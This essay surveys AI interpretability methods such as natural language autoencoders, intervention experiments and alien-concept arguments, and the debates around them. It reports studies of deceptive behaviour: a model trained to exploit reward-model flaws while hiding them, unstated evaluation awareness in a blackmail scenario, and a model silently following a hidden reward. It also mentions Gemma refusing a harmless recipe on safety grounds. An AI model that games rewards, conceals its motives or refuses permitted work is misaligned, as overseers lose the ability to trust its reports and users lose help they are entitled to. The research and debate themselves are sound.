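An observer can put into words some of what Claude does not report. Claude was tracking the length of a line, which an observer could state as "This line has 46 characters", while no number appeared in the lens. A sentence in the past tense strongly activated a probe for tense in the part of the activation outside the J-space, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. At most about 15 per cent of a sparse autoencoder's entries in any layer belonged to the J-space, not counting those that merely prompt the next word. The entries outside it were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. One responded to the variable in a loop that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in a citation.

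Part of the remainder may be content that Claude could report but the lens missed. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". The researchers built a second version from passages that lead up to a given word, and it handled words of up to four tokens about as well as short ones. Both versions produce only a list of concepts, without the relations between them.

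The conversation that Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered in Russian is harder to interpret. An automated investigator applied the Jacobian lens to a single layer and found nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka", although the NLA's descriptions included references to Russian earlier. Claude may have represented the user as Russian in a form that an NLA could describe but Claude could not report, or the NLA's descriptions may have been false. This test can't show which, because its designers treated the NLA's findings as the correct answers.

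In all these examples, researchers either looked for properties they could already name or labelled what they found. The examples show that people can state the content of some of the remainder, but not how much of it. Some of it may have a clear function but no obvious meaning. For example, one component that Claude uses for addition responds when both numbers fall in certain ranges, mostly 25 to 40 after subtracting any multiples of 50, and pushes the output towards the matching approximate sum. We can say exactly what activates the component and what it does, but it is less clear that it represents anything a person would recognise as a thought about the two numbers.

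The same question arises on a larger scale with the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The researchers traced how Sonnet 4.5 solved it and found that most of the influence on the answer passed through the unnamed remainder outside the J-space. The number 21 appeared in the J-space already computed, and swapping the 4 or the 17 there had practically no effect. An observer can say that the model adds 4 and 17 somewhere outside the J-space, but nobody has shown whether each intermediate state also has content that a sentence could express, or only a role in the calculation.

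## How could anyone tell whether a translation is true?

Nobody can directly compare a sentence with an activation, so Anthropic counts a description from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) as good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Interpretability researchers have traditionally relied on intervention instead, changing a model's internals and observing the effect. A description can pass one test and fail the other.

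### Replacing Texas with California

The standard example of a successful intervention uses a question with an unstated intermediate step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their attribution graph, a map of which internal features contributed to which, showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". The graph was still only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, so they tested it by suppressing the Texas feature and putting a California feature in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento".

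This is good evidence because the experiment could easily have failed. If the Texas feature had accompanied the word "Dallas" without contributing to the answer, the model would have kept answering "Austin". The result leaves open whether the California feature represents California or only promotes the word "Sacramento". Researchers can tell these apart by making the same replacement in other questions. When they swapped France for China, the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed.

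A deeper doubt is that the Texas feature belongs to a substitute model. To make the graph, the researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude using components that people could inspect. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biologists studying a laboratory animal and drawing conclusions about another species. Two mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test and still work differently, so parts of the substitute may correspond to nothing in Claude. But the researchers observed the effect of the swap in Claude itself. If the substitute had badly misrepresented Claude's computation, its predictions would probably have failed. The experiment therefore shows that something in Claude represents which state is involved and affects the answer, though Claude may not divide the computation into the same parts as the substitute.

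Intervention also takes a lot of human effort. Each graph has to be worked through for a single prompt, and a commercial model answers billions of them. This is much of the appeal of a translator with a built-in automatic score.

### A shelf number is not a plot summary

Suppose every card in a library catalogue has a shelf number and a summary of the book. Someone tests the cards by handing each one to a librarian and checking that she fetches the right book. Every card with a correct number passes, even if some summaries describe the wrong book, because a shelf number is enough to find a book but contains nothing about its plot.

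Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests an NLA's descriptions in a similar way. Some of the words in a description identify the activation, and others characterize it by stating what it does in the model. The reconstructor needs only to identify the activation, so a high score doesn't show that the characterization is true. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas. A reconstructor that recovered only the concept of Texas from each would score them equally, but only "the state where Dallas is" indicates how the model got from the question to Austin. (A real activation holds more than Texas, so in practice the scores would differ.)

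The distinction is less clear for an NLA than for a catalogue card. If an activation contains a plan to end a line with "rabbit", a true statement of the plan also helps to identify the activation, so training should favour it. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that training rewards a false statement just as much if it brings the reconstruction equally close. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that true claims helped the reconstruction most but related false ones also helped, which fits both points. However, their experiment tested only claims about the text the model had read, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

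Šekrst and Geld propose to bring back intervention. They want NLAs to print statements about what a state does separately from statements that identify it, and to mark statements about what it does as hypotheses until someone has tested them. A tester would edit such a statement and rebuild the activation from the edited text. If the reconstruction stayed the same, the score did not support the statement. If it changed, the tester could add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaved as predicted.

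### True descriptions against false rivals

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measures how well a slightly false description can score, using one publicly released NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. It took descriptions of activations from 40 conversations and compared each with up to eight rivals. The NLA's own reconstructor was the judge. It converted both descriptions into activations, and the description whose reconstruction was closer in direction to the real activation won. This judge has big advantages over a human overseer, because it was trained alongside the verbalizer and can use the real activation.

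The right description won all 320 comparisons when the rivals described other conversations. Denamganaï then had a language model write rivals that changed a single claim and kept nearly all the original wording. One replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a user's question about trademark compliance. Against these rivals, the right description won only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The figure comes from 35 conversations, after a check removed rivals whose meaning had not really changed. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 (standard error 6.7 percentage points), so the judge may have done no better than chance.

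The falsified descriptions still picked out their own activation from among 40 in 94.9 per cent of cases, compared with 95.0 per cent for the originals. The score was more sensitive to a change of wording than to a false claim. Changing one claim increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by only 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. A description of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

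Denamganaï's test covers a single NLA and includes only claims that can be checked against the conversation. Someone who read the conversation could presumably spot most of the false alternatives without an interpretability tool, although Denamganaï has not yet run that comparison. Claims about what a model plans or intends could score better or worse on such a test.

The test also assumes that the original descriptions are true, which is doubtful. When Lek and colleagues checked the NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the source texts failed to support at least three-quarters of the claims. If the original claim is already false, replacing it with another falsehood gives the judge nothing to detect, and the original should win about half the time. Suppose only 20 per cent of the altered claims were true to begin with. Even a judge that always recognised a true claim would then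 score

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

which is almost exactly what Denamganaï found. The tiny angles make it unlikely that the reconstructor is anywhere near that good, and the altered claims may have been truer than average. But the test would be more informative if it used only claims that someone had already confirmed.

### Training the model so that claims can be checked

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion about a released NLA by altering 1,517 specific claims one at a time. The reconstruction depended detectably on only about 2 per cent of them. That figure is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a related check, the method picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

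Dingeto also built small artificial settings, such as stories generated from a fill-in-the-blank template, where the true content of every activation was known. In these settings, verbalizers and reconstructors that trained together developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstruction depended on. An independently trained reconstructor depended on this wording far less. Fraser-Taliente et al. and Denamganaï looked for private codes in full-sized NLAs and found little sign of them, so the codes may be a danger mainly in simpler settings or with more training.

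Dingeto's proposal is to change the model that people want to read, instead of the translator. While the model trains, simple classifiers try to read certain chosen facts from its activations, and training rewards the model for their success as well as for predicting text. It minimises

loss = (error in predicting text) + *w* × (error of the classifiers)

where *w* sets how much the classifiers matter. Afterwards, researchers fit fresh probes to the model's activations and use them to check what a verbalizer claims.

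Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with facts about which words had appeared in the recent text. Given one true claim and one false claim from the verbalizer, the probe scored the true one higher 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a model without the special training. In another test, an adversary inserted into each description the lie that lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for lying, but the probe still ranked the true version above the lie 95 per cent of the time. Without the special training, it did no better than chance. When Dingeto chose 64 words, the training had no clear effect on how well the model predicted text.

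The proposal is promising for facts that developers can list in advance, although most of the evidence comes from single training runs. The probes worked no better than in an ordinary model for words that Dingeto had not chosen. Developers also have to continue the extra training, because the facts become harder to read within a few hundred steps of ordinary training. The probes show what an activation stores, but the model may not use it, since altering the stored content barely changed the model's behaviour.

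A larger obstacle for safety is that the classifiers need correct answers to learn from. A program can check whether the word "copyright" appeared in a text, but nobody can reliably label examples by whether the model intended to deceive.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

Researchers can check some claims about a model's processing with a second method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which Opus 4.6 had to work out a sum whose answer is 491, using a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed the features for the tool's answer.

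Šekrst and Geld point out that this kind of confirmation tends to be missing in the cases that matter most, such as deliberate deception or unspoken evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In one run of a blackmail scenario like the one Gurnee and colleagues used, Opus 4.6 did not attempt blackmail, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But NLA descriptions attributed to it the thought that "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

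To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. They flagged a transcript if another model judged that any of its 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. This measure flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the responses contained no stated suspicion. Since one description is enough to flag a transcript, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand descriptions would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. Results from ordinary use make this explanation less likely, because the measure flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

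Nobody can observe what Opus believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the model's belief ought to change. They used three manipulations:

- They compared evaluations with ordinary use. The measure was generally higher on evaluations.
- They added to the model's activations a direction derived from a prompt stating that it was being tested, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.
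- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These results show that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. As Šekrst and Geld point out, this state need not be a belief about being tested, since a state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark layouts would also be stronger in evaluations and weaker after a realistic rewrite. Some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness support their point. One described the text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and another referred to the conventions of exam-style multiple-choice questions. A model could recognise such a format without concluding anything about who was asking or why.

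Of the three manipulations, adding the direction is the hardest to explain by artificial wording, because the direction came from an explicit statement that the model was being tested. But researchers put the idea of a test into the activation themselves, so finding it there shows only that the verbalizer can read it. Whether the model believed it was being tested during the original evaluations remains open.

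A better experiment would separate artificial wording from evidence of a test, since the realistic rewrites changed both. One turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Researchers could leave the problem in its exam format and add a convincing reason to think that nobody was testing the model, such as a student's explanation that the problem came from a homework sheet. The measure should then fall if it tracks the model's belief that it is being tested, and stay about the same if it tracks the format.

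The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail evaluation, the model stated its suspicions in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. This was partly because the measure samples only 50 tokens from a response of thousands, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to a stated suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test.

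### From "rewarded" to "penalized"

The same objection applies to the even-number experiment, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer as evidence that an NLA captured a belief. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included in its instructions a short formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

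The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of a single token, the closing bracket after the formula. They shifted the model's activation to match, as they had with the rabbit couplet, but averaged the shift over five descriptions. The model became much more likely to give an odd number, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The model still answered with numbers, so the change had not simply confused it.

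Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. But a change to a record of the instructions, or a general aversion to even numbers, would also have led the model to answer with more odd numbers.

The researchers could narrow this down by giving the model a formula that rewarded odd numbers and adding the same change to its activation. The model should then prefer even numbers if the change means "penalty instead of reward", but keep giving odd ones if the change only discourages even numbers. But a switch to even numbers would still not distinguish a belief about the reward from a record of the instructions.

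The original effect is also fragile. Small details of the prompt, including the size of the reward, changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public service. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how Opus usually treats rewards, but the intervention can still show what a state did under the conditions in which it worked.

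### Eliciting latent knowledge

These difficulties are instances of a general problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The system may know that the diamond is gone, but people watching the video cannot tell. They therefore want to train a reporter, a second component that answers questions about what the system knows.

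Trainers can train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as an ordinary day with no thief. A reporter that honestly translates the system's knowledge will get all of these right, but so will one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two differ only when the video is misleading, and in those cases nobody can tell the trainers which answer is right. More examples of the same kind would not help, because both reporters already answer them correctly.

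An NLA avoids part of this problem because its main training does not reward a description for sounding right to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer might therefore report honestly even if the model it reads would not. The verbalizer also receives only one activation, not the whole conversation, so it has less to guess from than the model would if asked directly. But it learns its style from another model's guesses, and later training does little to correct them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed this by starting from implausible guesses. An NLA could therefore give the account that an outside observer would find natural, as long as that account also identified the activation.

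Denamganaï distinguishes claims about the text the model read, claims that the activation itself settles, and claims about the whole process, including what the model plans. Researchers can check claims about the text without access to what the model knows, but they can't check the other two kinds this way. To test those, they can deliberately produce an internal state, so that they know what it is. Denamganaï suggests keeping a conversation the same while pushing the model's activations towards one personality or another. Someone with only the conversation could not tell the two versions apart, so a translator that can must be using the activations. Researchers would still have to confirm by other means that they had produced the intended state.

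Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran another test with a known answer, using a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the model that scored its responses, and to hide that it was doing so. It had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. An AI investigator with an NLA could identify this motive without access to the training data, even though the NLA had never trained on the documents. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. This is some of the best evidence that an NLA can reveal knowledge that its own training did not supply, although the NLA started from a copy of the model that had learned it.

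The layer mattered, however. An NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual flaws the model was exploiting, but not the general motive, so a developer who chose that layer might have concluded that the model had no such motive. Success with planted motives makes the translator more credible, to the extent that motives that arise in ordinary training resemble planted ones.

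### When more than one explanation passes

Interventions have a limit of their own, because several explanations may pass the same test. For example, a network might turn on a light when exactly one of two switches is up. It could compute whether at least one switch is up and whether both are, and turn the light on if the first is true and the second is false. Or it could check whether only the left switch is up and whether only the right one is, and turn the light on in either case. Both methods produce the same outputs, so one would hope to find out which one the network uses by intervening on its internal states.

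Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this hope on networks that had learned simple logical functions of this kind. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Different sets of components could reproduce the same behaviour, and one set could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms could also pass the causal tests on a single network. The usual standards of mechanistic interpretability therefore do not guarantee a unique explanation, even for networks this small. Larger networks may allow fewer rival explanations or more, but nobody can list all the candidates to find out.

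*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves a more extreme result about causal abstraction, a formal version of the intervention standard. Under causal abstraction, an algorithm counts as an account of a network if some map connects the network's internal states to the algorithm's steps, so that changing the states matched to a step has the predicted effect on the output. Researchers usually allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm.

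A powerful enough map can perform the computation it attributes to the network. Suppose a network stores the numbers 4 and 17 but never adds them. A map could take both numbers from the activation, add them and report that the network represents 21. To change the 21 to 30, it could search for any activation that makes the network output 30. The intervention would succeed, and the network would appear to be adding. Sutter and colleagues trained maps that passed every such test on language models with random weights, even though those models could not do the task, which was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names.

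Restricting researchers to linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks represent things linearly, and a linear map would miss anything stored in another form. An NLA is far from linear, since its verbalizer and reconstructor are both large language models. But the maps in the random-weights experiment were trained on the same interventions they later passed, while the NLA's reconstructor was trained only to rebuild activations. Nobody trained it to make Opus choose odd numbers when a description mentioned a penalty. With a translator this powerful, an intervention is much stronger evidence if the translator has had no chance to learn how to pass it.

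## Could an AI have concepts that no human language can express?

A translation of a model's internal states can include only what the target language can express, even if everything in it is true. Natural language autoencoders produce English text, the Jacobian lens is limited to a fixed vocabulary, and people label sparse autoencoder features with words they already know. If a model had a concept that no human language could express, these methods would either miss it or report the nearest familiar concept instead.

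People who worry about this may have quite different situations in mind. The mildest is a concept that has no word but can be explained. English has no single word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, but "a warm, cosy feeling, often in company" conveys most of it. Similarly, researchers found an entry in Claude that responded to the first digit of a page range in a citation. Nobody had needed a word for this before, and a phrase was enough to describe it.

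An AI might also have a concept that people can state only at impractical length. Suppose a system sorts patients into two groups using twenty yes-or-no facts about each, which allow 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If the sorting followed no pattern, a description would have to list the group for every combination, which takes about a million bits. Each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so the description would need at least 63,000 tokens, the length of a short book. With forty facts it would need about 66 billion. Networks learn patterns rather than arbitrary tables, so real descriptions should be much shorter, but a pattern that is simple for a network may still need a long description in English.

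The most extreme possibility is a concept that nobody could state at any length. This is harder to make sense of, because we can always write out the network's weights and say that the internal state carrying the concept occurs whenever a certain calculation with those weights gives a result above a certain number. That description tells a reader exactly when the state occurs but not what it represents. A concept would be inexpressible only if a reader with that description and unlimited time still couldn't work out what the state represents.

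### The case for alien content

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have contents that humans lack. In one example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances of this factor. The factor could be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name. But it could cut across categories such as disease and weather so thoroughly that people would not know what sort of thing to look for.

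Even then, people would know that the system was sorting things into a category, and they might learn the category from examples. Cappelen and Dever add a stranger case, a system that makes maps and can redesign its own methods. It adopts unfamiliar geometries, merges spatial relations with political ones and lets the meaning of each symbol depend on all the others. Eventually its maps might contain nothing that a person could recognise as a claim about a place. Even a system that writes in English might have concepts that no human language can express, since it could print "Lucie is high risk" and use the words to express something else.

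These examples show that alien content is conceivable, which is all that Cappelen and Dever claim for much of their paper. They don't show that it is likely. The map-maker's developers would need a way to tell whether each redesign was an improvement, such as checking whether vehicles reached their destinations faster. That would connect the maps to a task people understand and give an interpreter a starting point for working out what the maps mean.

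AI systems might also acquire contents in an alien way. Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word or state mean what it does. For humans, the answer might involve speakers' intentions or a word's causal history. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the words of GPT-3, an early large language model, might owe their meaning partly to how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, selected and stored text that the model was trained on. An AI could acquire familiar contents in such a way, or alien contents in a familiar way.

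Cappelen and Dever argue that contents must serve a purpose, such as helping us judge whether an action or a change of mind was reasonable. They imagine someone who insists that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, on the grounds that the position of quartz crystals determines meaning for rocks. They reject this because the crystals serve no such purpose. An AI that steers an economy could pass this test. If we made the best sense of its successes and failures by treating its outputs as probabilities over strategies in a game, that would be a reason to count those probabilities as its contents.

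### Communicating without a shared concept

Cappelen and Dever think people could communicate with such a system, or at least come close. One method, which they call bridging, pairs an alien content with a human one that is similar, overlaps with it or plays a corresponding role. For example, a description of a painting leaves out much of what the painting shows but captures part of it. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, yet someone who takes it to mean "I am in pain" will usually respond sensibly.

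The other method is integration, in which people acquire the alien concept themselves. Simply coining a word, say "gloobish", and defining it as "whatever makes the AI's red light flash" would give people a label without understanding, like defining a word to mean whatever the first line of the *Iliad* means in Greek. Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to take on the meaning of the AI's own category, just as a medical term used by an ordinary speaker gets its meaning from experts. They admit that this might not work, since people defer to experts partly because experts know things, and an AI may not know anything in that sense.

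Bridging could matter for safety. If a system had no concept of injury, its developers could not simply tell it to avoid injuring people. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a concept in the system that is suitably related to human flourishing. But people would judge the match on the cases they had thought to check. A concept that agreed with "injury" in all of those cases but differed in a rare one would seem to match perfectly until that case came up.

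### Davidson's objection

Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that a wholly untranslatable way of thinking is not a coherent idea. He took having a conceptual scheme to go with having a language, so a radically different scheme would be a language that nobody could translate into ours. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To count as a scheme at all, the language must fit the world or the speakers' experience.
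2. Saying that its sentences fit all the evidence adds nothing to saying that they are true.
3. An alien scheme would therefore be a set of sentences that are largely true but untranslatable.
4. We have no grasp of what it is for a sentence in another language to be true that is independent of translation. We understand what makes "Schnee ist weiss" true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white.
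5. So we cannot make sense of a scheme that is largely true and untranslatable.

If this is right, evidence that nobody could translate a system's states at all would also be evidence that they were not thoughts.

Davidson also considered partial failure, where people can translate most of a language but not all of it. He argued that to interpret anyone, we must assume that they agree with us about most things, and that we can identify disagreements only against that background. When we find one, we don't have to conclude that the speaker has a different concept rather than a different belief. Suppose a diagnostic system's "malignant" label matches the doctors' judgement for 95 tumours out of 100. The system might have a slightly different concept of malignancy, or it might have the same concept and make different judgements about the other five tumours.

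The practical problem remains on either account, because a doctor who took the label at face value would misread the system about five patients. Davidson's argument, if it works, rules out a completely alien mind. It allows local mismatches, and casts doubt only on whether we should call them differences of concept. These mismatches are also the more realistic danger, because an AI that people use will share a good deal with them.

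Cappelen and Dever reply that an interpreter might recognise a system's activity as intelligent sorting and still have no categories that match the system's. They add that Davidson's method applies only to things with beliefs and desires, which AI systems may lack. The second reply is risky for them, since Davidson could answer that a system without beliefs has nothing to translate. The first is stronger, and neural networks give it some support that human speakers could not, because researchers can change a network's internal state and see that it affects behaviour before anyone has translated it. Davidson's defenders could still call such a state a mechanism without content. A translation that omitted it would then lose no meaning, but it would leave out part of what causes the system's behaviour.

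### Would different learners arrive at the same concepts?

How common mismatches are depends partly on the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learners tend to converge on the same concepts because the world's structure makes those concepts useful. To predict where a thrown ball will land, a learner can ignore nearly everything about its atoms and track its position, speed and mass. A human, an octopus and a neural network with limited resources would all benefit from finding roughly those quantities.

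In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes what he thinks would follow if the hypothesis failed. He traces most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist about AI, to whether the hypothesis holds. Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In the extreme version of Wentworth's scenario, nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into the terms the AI uses to model the world, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system.

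Most technical approaches to alignment would then fail. Developers could not give the AI human values or get it to follow instructions as people mean them. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would apply its own idea of a human, and might replace us with something that met that idea using fewer resources. Interpretability would find only loose correlations that broke down in new situations. Wentworth says that a 99 per cent chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world. He says the more likely failure is that an accurate translation exists but is very long, so developers would need great precision to instil it. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

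Wentworth is concerned with translating human concepts into the AI's terms. An interpreter needs the reverse translation, and one can succeed without the other. For example, an AI that had every human concept and many others could understand its instructions perfectly and still have thoughts that no human could read.

Several commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that an AI could be both capable and so alien, because it has to deal with humans. One argued that any efficient model of a system closely tied to human behaviour, such as human text, will represent what people value, since treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Another pointed out that an AI with entirely different concepts could not learn from human science books and would have to discover everything for itself, which might take decades.

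Wentworth answered with a toy example of an AI that simulates the whole world at the level of quantum fields. It could predict what a person would say by simulating the person's particles, and choose its words by simulating their effects, without using concepts such as "company" or "consent". To give it an instruction, people would have to specify what they meant in terms of fields. Another participant added that such an AI would match human judgements in training, while there were real humans to simulate. If it were later asked what a person would approve of when no person was present, it might extrapolate in a way that nobody would recognise as approval.

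The example shows that predicting text does not logically require human concepts. It is weak evidence about real systems, because the simulation would take an impossible amount of computation, and a learner with limited computation would benefit from using the concepts that people use. Researchers have also found human concepts in language models, including the concept of France that Claude uses to answer several kinds of question. But an AI could have a concept of human values without being guided by it, as the commenter who expected AIs to represent our values acknowledged.

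Convergence may also be stronger for some concepts than for others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced AI will keep familiar concepts of perceptible things such as dogs and tables, since there may be no better way to tell what people count as a dog than to use the features people use. It predicts much more divergence in mathematics and fundamental physics, where humans keep replacing their concepts with better ones, and in concepts invented for a purpose. The concept of a pawn, for example, depends on the game of chess, and an AI may invent concepts for activities that people have never taken up.

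Yudkowsky's own comment on the post is milder than the passage Wentworth quoted. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects concepts about possible actions to differ more from ours, and concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings to differ most. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand" because it might have nothing that corresponds to effort. He puts human values in this last group, along with corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. If he is right, the concepts that matter most for alignment are among the least likely to be shared, and we can learn little about them from finding "France" or "spider" inside a model.

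### Translating between models without a dictionary

Some evidence for convergence comes from text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a vector, or list of numbers, so that search software can find passages with similar meanings. Two such models usually give quite different numbers for the same passage. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a network to convert one model's vectors into another's without showing it any passage in both forms. The task is like aligning two unlabelled maps of the same city by the shape of the streets.

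Jha and colleagues trained each translator on one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages. Training rewarded the translator for producing vectors that a second network could not distinguish from the target model's own, for recovering the original vector after translating it there and back, and for preserving the relations between pairs of passages. The researchers then tested whether a translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to its vectors for the other 8,191 passages in a batch.

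The 20 tests covered every pairing of five models in both directions. In 14 of them, the untranslated vectors almost never matched the right passage, while the translated ones matched it 82 to 100 per cent of the time. The other six involved three models built on the same base, whose vectors matched almost perfectly before any translation. The 14 results are striking because only the arrangement of the vectors could have guided the translator.

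The translator worked less well on unfamiliar text. For one pair of models, it found the right passage 84 per cent of the time on material like its training data, but only 1 per cent of the time on medical records. Yet the average cosine between the translated and true vectors fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The records were probably so similar that small errors were enough to mix them up. As with the fraction of variance explained, the average score was good even though important distinctions had been lost.

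Jha and colleagues take their results as support for the idea that models with the same kind of data and training objective converge on a universal structure. But all of these models learned from text that people wrote, so they may agree because they absorbed the same human categories. The translator also maps numbers to numbers, so if two models shared a concept that no person had, it would carry that concept across just as well without helping anyone understand it.

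### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

A system that never learned from humans is a better place to look for non-human concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for new chess concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

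They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a direction in its activation space that separated the two at every step. They then tested whether example positions for each direction could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose the same moves, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. To select for novelty, they kept only directions they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from games between strong humans, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

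Each grandmaster attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Each player had only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the last improvement amounts to one more correct answer. The paper describes no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The results suggest that the players learned something, but they don't show how much of it was the intended concept.

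The players could put AlphaZero's ideas into words once they had seen them, even though these ideas had been missing from human play in such positions. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, planning to retreat it afterwards to the square the grandmaster had chosen right away. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained in ordinary chess terms how the advanced pawn would become a target. In another position, AlphaZero planned to push a pawn in front of its own king, which the player described as "not natural" but could follow.

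Schut and colleagues taught with examples because no words for the concepts existed, and relied on the players to generalise. Their success shows that people can grasp a machine's concept before anyone has put it into words. It does not show that people could grasp all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers had discarded every candidate that they could not teach to another network. Many of the discarded candidates may have been noise or applied to a single position, but the same filter would also have removed any concepts beyond human understanding.

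### Coining new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose to close such gaps with neologisms, new words for concepts that only people or only machines have. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, given enough of them, but object that long descriptions are clumsy and hard to combine. Without the word "house", for example, it would be hard to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also think a new word guards against false familiarity, because a researcher who labels a state "sentiment" will tend to assume it matches the human idea.

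Researchers coined new words for Google's Gemma by adding an entry to the model's vocabulary for each word and training only that entry's vector. They gave the model prompts that contained the word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one, and adjusted the vector until the word made responses like the preferred ones more likely.

The researchers used two of the words to teach Gemma human concepts. One stood for keeping to a requested length. Gemma never met the test's length limits when asked in plain English, but met them much more often when asked with the new word. The other stood for variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a number chosen at random. With the new word, its guesses varied far more.

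A third word was meant to work in the opposite direction and capture what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. Hewitt and colleagues had the model score several of its own responses to each prompt, then trained the word on the best and the worst. Gemma rated responses 3.8 out of 5 on average when they asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the reverse. The difference is modest, but Gemma rated almost everything a 4, which left little room for a larger one. Gemma refused, on safety grounds, to give a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense.

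This is the closest thing to "gloobish" built in these studies. The model responds to the word, and people can use it in sentences, but they learn what it means by reading the responses and describing them in English, for example as effusive or as refusals. The experiment therefore shows that people can refer to a model's concept before they understand it, but it doesn't show that English can't express the concept.

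### Building a shared language instead

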